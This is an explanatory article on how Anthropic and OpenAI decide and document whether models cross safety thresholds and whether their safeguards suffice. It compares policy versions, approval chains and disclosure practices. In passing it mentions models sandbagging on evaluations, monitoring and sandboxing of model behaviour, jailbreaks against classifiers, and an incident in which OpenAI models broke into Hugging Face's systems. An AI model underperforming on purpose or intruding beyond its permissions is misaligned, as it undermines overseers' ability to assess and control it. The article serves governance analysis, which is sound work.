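# How AI developers decide and document whether a model crosses a safety threshold and whether its safeguards suffice

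## What is a threshold or safeguard determination?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both have published a safety framework, a policy that specifies the protections required at each dangerous level of model ability and who in the company decides. A determination is a formal decision under such a framework about whether a model has reached a described level of ability, or whether its protections are good enough.

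Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Developers adopted these policies voluntarily. California and the European Union now regulate some of what the policies cover, but the company that sets a threshold still runs its own tests, decides whether its model has crossed the threshold, and has a product to sell. GovAI observes that even the fuller risk reports Anthropic introduced in 2026 rest largely on self-reporting. Outsiders who want to check a determination therefore depend heavily on what the developer recorded and chose to publish.

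### Thresholds and safeguards

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (the use of AI to speed up AI research). The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the Critical level must have them during development.

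Deciding whether a model crosses the High threshold for biology takes a good deal of judgement. A model crosses it if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". Nobody can test that directly without helping novices to build weapons. A developer can test whether the model knows how to fix a failed laboratory procedure or can order materials online, and must then use the scores to argue that the model does or does not give that level of help. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for its automated tests in advance, which is a score suggesting that the model may have reached the High level. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders, then weighs the scores with the other evidence, including how far to trust the tests.

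Some thresholds apply to a company as a whole rather than to a single model. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a company reaches the threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also reaches the threshold if it observes AI capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal period, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, the same period brings two periods' growth, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

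A company can meet this threshold before any one of its models does, because expectations about future models count. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US securities regulator on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The system card (the public document on testing and safety that accompanies a release) for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated a day earlier. In it, Anthropic placed the model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's statement to the regulator was about a trend across models rather than this one model.

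Safeguards are the measures that limit misuse, theft or unsafe behaviour of a model. For misuse, the update page for Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a plan from October 2024 with four layers: controls on who gets access, classifiers (models that screen prompts and answers in real time), slower monitoring that examines exchanges in more depth, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's restrictions). Theft mainly means theft of the weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the classifiers, so developers have to rely on computer security to protect them. To limit unsafe behaviour by the model itself, developers use sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitor what the model does.

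According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, then gives more weight to the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend) once people are using it. A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers, so determinations can come well before a launch.

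### Three separate decisions

When a company announces that a model is safe enough to release, it has made three decisions, and they rest on different evidence.

Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on what it can do, ideally tested with its refusals switched off. Whether the safeguards suffice depends on how well they hold up under attack, including how hard the classifiers are to fool and how quickly the monitors catch someone who gets past them. The residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Whether it is acceptable depends on what the company thinks the benefits are worth, so test results can inform that judgement but can't settle it.

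Anthropic keeps decisions about thresholds, safeguards and risk acceptance fairly distinct on paper. For each threat, it undertakes to analyse the absolute risk left after its protections and to discuss whether it has crossed the relevant threshold and, where applicable, whether its protections meet the matching standard. It then explains separately whether benefits justify the risk. OpenAI separates the threshold and safeguards decisions, with a report for each, but makes risk acceptance part of the safeguards decision, in which SAG asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Readers must infer from the reasoning how much risk OpenAI counted as sufficiently small.

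A developer and an outside evaluator can agree that a model's risk is low but disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's account of automated research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had not declared the threshold crossed at that point, and Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed".

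A developer can also release a model that has crossed a threshold even when protections fall short of the standard the developer thinks right. The usual argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. If an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the risk report needs explicit approval from both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent body that elects members of the board. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards when another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the other developer.

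### Showing an ability and ruling it out

A successful demonstration, such as finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software and writing a working attack, is strong evidence that a model has an ability. If a threshold requires reliability, testers only need more demonstrations of the same sort. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may have prompted it badly, given it too few tools, or stopped too early. A rule-out, which is a showing that the model lacks the ability a threshold describes, therefore has to account for approaches the testers didn't try.

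Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can in a test, through prompting, tools or fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task). OpenAI aims to test at the highest settings, using a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). If it plans to release the weights, it also fine-tunes the model, because an attacker could do the same. It still treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use.

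This makes it hard to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. For simplicity, we can treat ability as a single number, with measured ability *m*, true ability *c* and threshold *T*, where *m* ≤ *c*. If *m* is above *T*, then so is *c*, and the model has crossed the threshold. If *m* is below *T*, *c* could still be above it, so someone has to estimate the gap between what the testers got out of the model and what a determined user could get. Nobody measures this gap directly, so a rule-out is only as good as the estimate.

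Tests can greatly understate a model's real ability for mundane reasons. In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason step by step) and best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts). It had disclosed this in an internal report and thought the risk of serious under-elicitation was low. In the same review, Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not confidently predict a related safety margin, a sixfold buffer for further scaling. A model might also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI responds by finding an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or else assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability.

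In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force for AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessment than the company liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, because it had promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer can go further and treat a model as over the threshold because the developer cannot show otherwise. This precautionary classification is not a finding that the model has the ability.

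In under four weeks, OpenAI went from describing its evidence about its Astra model to making a claim about the model itself. On August 7, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had Critical ability in cyberattacks. After gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it said in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that it now believed the model met the threshold.

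### One model, from test to publication

In an invented example, a developer is midway through training a model called Heron. The developer's test team saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model as it stands, and runs automated biology tests on it. Heron scores 58 per cent, just under the 60 per cent at which the team had planned to look more closely. The nearly finished version scores 71, so the team prepares a variant that does not refuse requests and gives it search tools. The team then asks biologists to compare novices who plan a harmless stand-in procedure with Heron's help against novices who work without it. Heron's group does better, though some of the biologists doubt that the advantage would survive in a real laboratory. The team includes all the results and these doubts in a capability report. The company's review group reads it, decides it cannot rule out that Heron crosses the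 threshold, and classifies the model as over it. Meanwhile, outside testers have been attacking Heron's safeguard classifiers. They find a jailbreak, engineers patch it, and the safeguards team writes a safeguards report that covers the attack, the patch and an estimate of what might still get through. Colleagues who wrote neither report look for flaws in both, and the review group recommends release with restricted access to some biology functions. The chief executive and a designated safety officer read the file with the objections attached, accept the remaining risk and sign, and the board receives a copy. On release day the developer publishes a system card. If it has signed the EU Code of Practice, it also gives the EU AI Office a document on Heron's risks and the reasons for releasing the model.

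At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and the chief executive together approve risk determinations, while at OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides.

### The documents

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability report: argues where a model stands against the thresholds | The developer's staff | Internal reviewers and decision-makers (SAG at OpenAI) | No, though developers publish some of the results |
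| Safeguards report: argues whether the protections are adequate | The developer's staff | The same people | No; OpenAI publishes information on safeguards for models over High |
| System card: reports testing and safety for a model at its release | The developer | Anyone | Yes |
| Risk Report: assesses the overall risk of Anthropic's models | Anthropic's subject-matter experts | The chief executive and RSO, then the board and LTBT; at least 200 employees see the final unredacted text | Yes, with redactions, every three to six months |
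| Model Report: sets out a model's risks and the reasons for releasing it | Developers that have signed the EU Code of Practice | The EU AI Office | Not necessarily in full |

A system card and a Risk Report share much of their content, but the Risk Report has to make an argument about all of the company's publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the part on misaligned models makes eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then lists limitations and gives an overall assessment of risk.

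The determination itself may appear elsewhere. Anthropic disclosed its November decision on automated research in a share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

### Timeline

- September 2023: Anthropic publishes version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- December 2023: OpenAI (2023) issues a beta version of its Preparedness Framework.
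- October 2024: Anthropic moves to version 2.0 and lists where it fell short of the first version's requirements.
- April 2025: OpenAI releases version 2, announced in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It drops the "low" and "medium" levels and adopts capability and safeguards reports, which it says parallel Anthropic's.
- February 2026: Anthropic rewrites its policy as version 3.0, introduces Risk Reports, and separates its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry.
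- May 2026: OpenAI (2026) adds a Frontier Governance Framework to address California's law and the EU Code of Practice.
- July 2026: Anthropic's version 3.4 takes effect, the fourth revision since February.
- August 2026: OpenAI says it is rewriting the Preparedness Framework now that models are approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

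## How does Anthropic get from test results to a signed decision?

Anthropic has used two procedures. Until February 2026, staff tested each model that was markedly stronger than the last, wrote a report on it, and passed the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who decided whether the model was still below the thresholds. Since then, the main document has been the Risk Report, which comes out every few months and covers many models. The same two people approve it, but the models it covers are already in use by the time it comes out.

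### Version 2.2: a report on each stronger model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 14, 2025 to February 24, 2026, contains the final version of the model-by-model procedure. The procedure relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are graded sets of safeguards. ASL-2 was the default. A model that reached certain capability thresholds needed ASL-3, which added protection against persistent attempts at misuse and against most attackers who might try to steal the model's weights.

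Anthropic first ran preliminary tests to check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model met that standard if automated tests in risky domains showed a fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning that the older model's design would have needed four times the training compute to match the new model's performance. It also met the standard if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic counted these by the calendar because it had no measure of their effect. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the RSO chose to call for a full assessment.

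The two conditions would normally have been met at about the same time. In an appendix, Anthropic estimated that training compute for frontier models had been growing by a factor of 4.2 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 2.8, for a combined factor of about 12. At that rate, effective compute quadruples in log 4 / log 12 ≈ 0.56 years, or a little under seven months. The compute condition therefore mattered mostly when progress was faster than its historical average.

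Once a model met a condition, staff had to show that it was unlikely to reach any threshold, barring surprising advances in widely available techniques for improving a finished model. The argument had four required parts, the first of which covered threat models. Staff had to make a compelling case that they had mapped the most likely and most damaging routes to harm (who would act, by what path, and which difficult step the model would help with) and had not left out any route that carried substantial risk. For biological and similar weapons, Anthropic considered an attacker with funding and up to a year to work but no specialist training. It compared what this person could achieve with full access to the model and with the online resources of 2023.

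The evaluations then had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the skills this attacker would need. Staff had to explain the results and check during testing that failures came from the model's lack of ability, not from badly designed tests. Researchers also had to show that they couldn't elicit sufficiently useful results with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's. They worked with a version without the safety training that might hide an ability, since an attacker might jailbreak or steal the model. At a minimum, they fine-tuned it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

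The last part was an informal forecast of whether further training and elicitation would raise the scores before the next full assessment. Anthropic said it would try to improve these forecasts until it could rely on them for judging risk, which implies that it couldn't yet. This was a weak point because the whole argument depended on how far the model was from a threshold, and rising scores could shrink that distance before the next assessment.

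Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. Staff wrote up the findings in a Capability Report, where they argued that the model was still far enough from the thresholds and made recommendations about deployment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the report had adequately supported that conclusion, and they settled any questions about deployment.

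Anthropic would generally ask internal and external experts for feedback on the report and the two executives' conclusions after the decision, to improve its methods for next time. For "high-stakes issues", the executives would "likely" ask for feedback before deciding. If they chose to go ahead, they had to send their decision, the report and any feedback to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) before the company moved forward. The policy gave neither body a vote at this point.

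If the argument failed, Anthropic had to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold, move it to ASL-3 safeguards, and test it again to confirm that it didn't need ASL-4. The company expected that it might be unable to rule out a threshold for a long time, even if its models had not been shown to be close to it. The rule put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to keep the lighter safeguards, so an uninformative test was a reason for more protection, at least on paper. For a model just below a threshold, the RSO could also limit further training until the stronger safeguards were ready.

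A Safeguards Report followed the same route from staff to executives to the Board and the LTBT, and the executives had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. If the report did not show that the safeguards were adequate, Anthropic had to restrict deployment and further scaling. The two executives could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If no such measure was sufficient, Anthropic was to withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete its weights. Anthropic expected to need these steps rarely.

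### Version 3.4: a report on all the models at once

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, has a simpler chain of approval. Internal subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Anthropic then asks other staff, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The drafters can use the comments to improve the report. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the RSO, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to approve the deployment or development plans that follow from it. After approving the report, they "promptly" send it to the Board and the LTBT, along with their decisions and the internal feedback.

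The Board and the LTBT must approve the report only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Otherwise, the two executives can sign alone. The policy does not specify who judges whether the role was major. Anthropic was more careful about redactions. Under the policy, a public report counts as too heavily redacted for readers to assess if any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the Board or the LTBT considers it so.

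Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and conduct as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers the publicly deployed models and any internal models that Anthropic has determined could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

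These intervals can add up. Suppose one report has a coverage date of January 1 and comes out on January 31, and the next comes out on July 31. A model that goes into service on January 2 would first appear in a Risk Report almost seven months later.

Anthropic partly closes this gap with off-cycle analyses of individual models. It must publish one when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any model whose main risks it has already analysed publicly. For an internal model, it must publish within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed, but the policy sets no deadline for making that determination. The policy also doesn't attach a number to "significantly", whereas version 2.2 specified a fourfold increase.

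At least 200 people see the unredacted report, and the much larger group of staff with regular clearance gets a minimally redacted version. Before July 2026, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to the full text. Anthropic narrowed access because the company was growing and some information was important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate widely. Those who see the unredacted report also act as a check on the public version, because they can complain if it omits something important. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and can also raise them with at least one executive who does not answer to the RSO.

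### Which checks moved

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What starts an assessment | Fourfold effective compute, six months of improvements, or the RSO's discretion | The calendar, or a model that Anthropic judges significantly more capable or riskier |
| Main document | Capability Report, with a Safeguards Report where needed | Risk Report |
| Internal feedback | Generally for future use; likely before high-stakes decisions | Before approval |
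| Board and LTBT receive the file | Before Anthropic proceeds | After the executives approve the report |
| Anthropic cannot show that a model is below a threshold | It treats the model as over the threshold | No general rule |
| What the public sees | Summaries when a model is deployed | The report itself, with redactions disclosed |

Anthropic has divided the role of the Capability Report among several publications. It now publishes a particular model's test results in the system card or an off-cycle analysis, and gives its view of the thresholds in the Risk Report. Outsiders get considerably more to read than under version 2.2, when Anthropic promised the public only summaries, although it did publish a Safeguards Report in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced the rewritten policy, calls the Safeguards Report a "proto-Risk Report" and says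 that writing it helped the company's own understanding and its public communication.

In exchange, Anthropic needs less in writing before it acts. Version 2.2 tied the file for the Board and the LTBT to the decision to deploy a particular model. The newer notice follows approval of a report on models that are already deployed. In April 2026, Anthropic added a requirement to brief the LTBT regularly on training, tests and safeguards, so its members may well hear about a model before release. But that requirement is looser than having to deliver a completed argument before proceeding.

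The change is clearest for internal deployment. For the period since the previous report, each Risk Report must discuss whether decisions to start using higher-risk models inside the company still appear reasonable. Anthropic may do more before deployment. Its August 2026 Risk Report has a section on a review process that precedes internal deployment, and under version 3.4 the RSO still approves relevant deployment decisions. But the policy does not set out the steps of such a review, so the company could change them without amending the policy.

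By contrast, colleagues' objections must now reach the executives along with the report, whereas under version 2.2 the executives might not see them until after an ordinary decision. This is an improvement because the person signing can still act on the objections. Version 3.4 also gives the LTBT a firmer role in arguments from marginal risk. A footnote to version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protections. The footnote belonged to a clause on policy changes, which required the Board's approval but only consultation with the LTBT.

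The most important older rule missing from version 3.4 is probably the one about failed arguments. The threshold for automated research, for example, is met if Anthropic determines that certain conditions hold, so a model stays below it while the company is undecided. Anthropic could therefore place Claude Mythos 5.2 below the threshold in November 2026 while calling the assessment uncertain. Under the older rule, it would have needed a positive case that the model was far enough from the threshold. The change matters less for weapons that already exist, because Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless of the next test result. It matters more for the higher thresholds, where stronger protections would be expensive and the company hasn't yet built all of them.

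### A determination between two reports

Anthropic found in November 2026, between Risk Reports, that it had met its threshold for automated research. On November 5, METR published its review of the August report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, responded in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy. Anthropic had already warned in an amended share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Zinner reports. It included the finding in the second amendment, on November 10.

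Version 3.4 did not require a fuller explanation at that point, because its off-cycle rules apply to individual models and this was a judgement about a trend. Anthropic had to discuss the threshold in its next Risk Report, due between November 2026 and February 2027, counting from August. The company can therefore disclose the most serious kind of finding in the policy as a sentence in a securities filing, months before it has to publish the reasoning.

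The evidence also shows that applying a numerical threshold, such as a doubling of the pace of progress, can still take a lot of judgement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter author thezvi summarises METR's central estimate as roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The central estimate is about at the threshold, and the range extends well to either side. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought that the threshold "has already been crossed", based on her reading of METR's findings and the policy. Someone who gave more weight to the bottom of the range could reasonably have waited before concluding that.

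Anthropic also revised the threshold's definition in April 2026 and again on July 8, a week before the date of the models that METR reviewed. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI dramatically speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows because other factors hold it back. Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". The reasoning is sensible, and Anthropic records it openly in the changelog. Still, changing a threshold as its models approach it invites suspicion, even though Anthropic soon concluded that it had crossed the revised threshold too.

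### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic says that tying stricter safeguards to capability thresholds worked in some respects. The need to meet ASL-3 pushed the company to develop better classifiers, and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025 at reasonable cost. Other companies also adopted similar frameworks.

The thresholds were much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act,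 but it found that its own uncertainty weakened its case. Governments were also moving slowly, and US federal policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher standards alone. It cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that security against top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to satisfy, but it thought that would undermine their purpose. It instead separated its own plans from its industry-wide recommendations.

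Anthropic also argues in the policy itself that if one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

These reasons do not all support the same changes. Ambiguity explains why the thresholds failed to persuade other people, but it is a poor reason for dropping the rule about failed arguments. That rule existed to settle ambiguous cases, and Anthropic says it dealt with its uncertainty by applying the safeguards anyway. The difficulty of meeting the higher levels is a better explanation. Moving a model to stronger protections by default is only useful if the developer can build them, and if it can't, the default commits it to stopping.

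The rewrite gave up that commitment. As GovAI points out, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level, so Anthropic's own test results could trigger a pause. Version 3.4 firmly commits Anthropic to delay as needed in only two situations, and both depend on what competitors are doing. In the first, Anthropic has a model over the automated-research threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that all of its competitors at that level can show their risks are contained, and it has not yet matched them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

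The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, and its chair Max Tegmark criticised Anthropic in November 2026 for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news summary. The criticism bears on Anthropic's argument from competition because Anthropic helps create the pressure it cites. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, but he wants legislation with speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without people doing the work. A law binding every developer would address the worry about pausing alone, but until one exists, the decision remains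 with the company.

### Lapses and the compliance review

In its October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed two procedural lapses besides the weak elicitation and the missing evidence for a sixfold safety buffer. It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and it replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy, even though the policy could be read as requiring an update. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

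None of the four lapses looks grave, and a three-day delay in exchange for better tests is easy to defend. Anthropic began tracking gaps systematically in response to the missing elicitation techniques. In the other three cases it changed the rules. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, removed the ambiguity about the autonomy tests, and replaced the sixfold buffer with a looser requirement for informal estimates. Each change had a reasonable justification, since the three-month cycle had favoured frequent testing over careful testing and nobody knew how to calculate the buffer. But Anthropic was reviewing its own conduct and could change any rule it had failed to meet.

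An outside review of compliance would help with this, and both versions of the policy commit Anthropic to commissioning one about once a year. The reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedural commitments, not whether its decisions were right. In version 2.2, Anthropic noted that nobody had done such a review for this kind of policy before. Its public log of policy updates contained no review results as of the entry for May 26, 2026, just over a year after that version took effect. Neither version commits Anthropic to publishing the findings, so a review may have taken place in private.

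Anthropic has also loosened its promise to disclose lapses. Under version 2.2, it promised to periodically release information about internal reports of possible non-compliance. Under version 3.4, it gives the Board quarterly updates on such reports and "may" notify the public if it confirms one that involves a material safety risk. The Risk Reports partly make up for this because they must cover noteworthy departures from previously described safeguards and any missed goals in Anthropic's published safety plan.

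A compliance reviewer would also have a harder job under the newer policy. A reviewer can easily check whether a report came out within six months or whether 200 employees could read it, and under version 2.2 could fairly easily check whether a Capability Report reached the Board before Anthropic deployed a model. But whether a new model was "significantly more capable" than its predecessors, or whether marginal risk played a "major role" in a decision, is a matter of opinion, and a reviewer who looks only at procedure has little basis for challenging Anthropic's answer.

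## How do OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers decide?

OpenAI still decides model by model, as Anthropic did until February 2026. Before a major release, staff report test results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The group advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision, and a board committee can review it. OpenAI set out this procedure in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company has been rewriting the framework since August 2026 but does not appear to have published a replacement.

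### Automated tests and the Capabilities Report

The procedure applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report covers the risks. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only employees will use it. It can also include a change to an existing model, such as releasing its weights. If it isn't clear whether the procedure applies, SAG decides. OpenAI can also assess a mid-training checkpoint if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

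Every covered model first goes through the automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. OpenAI adopted them because it had begun releasing models too often to run a long study on each one. The biology tests, for example, cover five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to the weapon's release. Setting the indicative thresholds in advance makes it harder for a team with a launch date to dismiss a worrying score.

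OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision, meaning that most of the models they flag are over the threshold, and high recall, meaning that they flag most of the models that are over it. Lowering the indicative threshold improves recall but usually produces more false alarms. OpenAI can tolerate some false alarms because it can check them with slower tests, called deep dives. A deep dive might involve biologists trying to get dangerous help from the model, a laboratory study, an assessment by an outside evaluator, or anything else that SAG requests.

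Deep dives can't catch models that the automated tests miss if only flagged models get them. For example, if the automated tests flag 90 per cent of the models over a threshold, and deep dives confirm 90 per cent of those, OpenAI would identify 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the models over the threshold. SAG could catch some of the missed models by ordering deep dives on models with low scores too. OpenAI says it will use periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests, but it sets no schedule for them.

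Staff compile the automated results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how SAG interprets them, such as a flaw in a test. SAG can then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deep dive. Its decision can go against the scores because OpenAI bases it on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The framework explicitly allows SAG to clear a model whose scores stayed below the indicative thresholds. It leaves SAG to decide what evidence is needed to clear a model whose scores exceeded them, though a deep dive showing that the test was too easy would presumably be enough.

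### The Safeguards Report

OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for SAG to decide whether it has. The safeguards it requires at the High level depend on the type of risk. For biology, it requires strong security and protections against misuse before release. For cyberattacks, it also requires protections against the model itself misbehaving before employees can use it on a large scale. For AI self-improvement, the only specific requirement is security. OpenAI says that reaching High in this area is a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and that it needs to have made progress on larger investments in safety by then.

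In the Safeguards Report, staff list the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm and match each one to specific protections. They also present evidence of how well the protections work, estimate the remaining risk, and note any limitations in the information. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so most releases may need little new testing. However, a mistake in the original report could carry over to every later model that relies on it.

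SAG considers this report together with the capability findings, the threat models it has already approved, and the risk from comparable models at other companies. If it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, it recommends deployment. It can also ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release.

This list doesn't give SAG the option of simply recommending that OpenAI not release the model. SAG can find the safeguards insufficient, which has a similar effect for the time being, but it is then expected to propose changes that would make release acceptable. OpenAI also asks SAG to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is a reasonable way to get useful advice, but it encourages the group to find a version of the launch that can go ahead.

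### The final decision

SAG's recommendations go to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. The leadership makes every final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk, and can reject SAG's recommendations or decide without its participation. OpenAI says that SAG cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by refusing to finish its review.

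The leadership also appoints SAG's members and its chair, who settles any decision the group needs to make. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed. OpenAI sensibly argues that short terms bring in new people while allowing some continuity, but they also mean that a member who objects to a launch depends on the leadership they are advising for another term. SAG is best understood as an expert adviser to the chief executive, with no power of its own to stop a release.

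OpenAI's board can reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from the leadership. On paper, OpenAI's board has a stronger role than Anthropic's, which must approve a Risk Report only when marginal risk plays a major role. However, OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes" without saying that it must receive the reports before a launch. If the committee learned about a problem after a launch, it could still order OpenAI to withdraw the model, but it could not recover weights already released to the public.

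The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, argues that the nonprofit kept total control in only one narrow area, safety and security decisions. The campaign wants the nonprofit to answer for how OpenAI handled the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the campaign is right about the restructuring, the board has less excuse than an ordinary company board for leaving these decisions to executives.

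OpenAI commits to keeping a record of the reports sent to SAG and of SAG's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, with limits on highly sensitive information. For major deployments, OpenAI also publishes the scope of its tests, the results in each risk area and its reasons for deploying the model. The framework does not mention an internal record of leadership's reasons for overruling SAG.

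### The people who prepare the evidence

The framework does not specify which team drafts the two reports. OpenAI has had a Preparedness team to assess catastrophic risks, but the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had divided the team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

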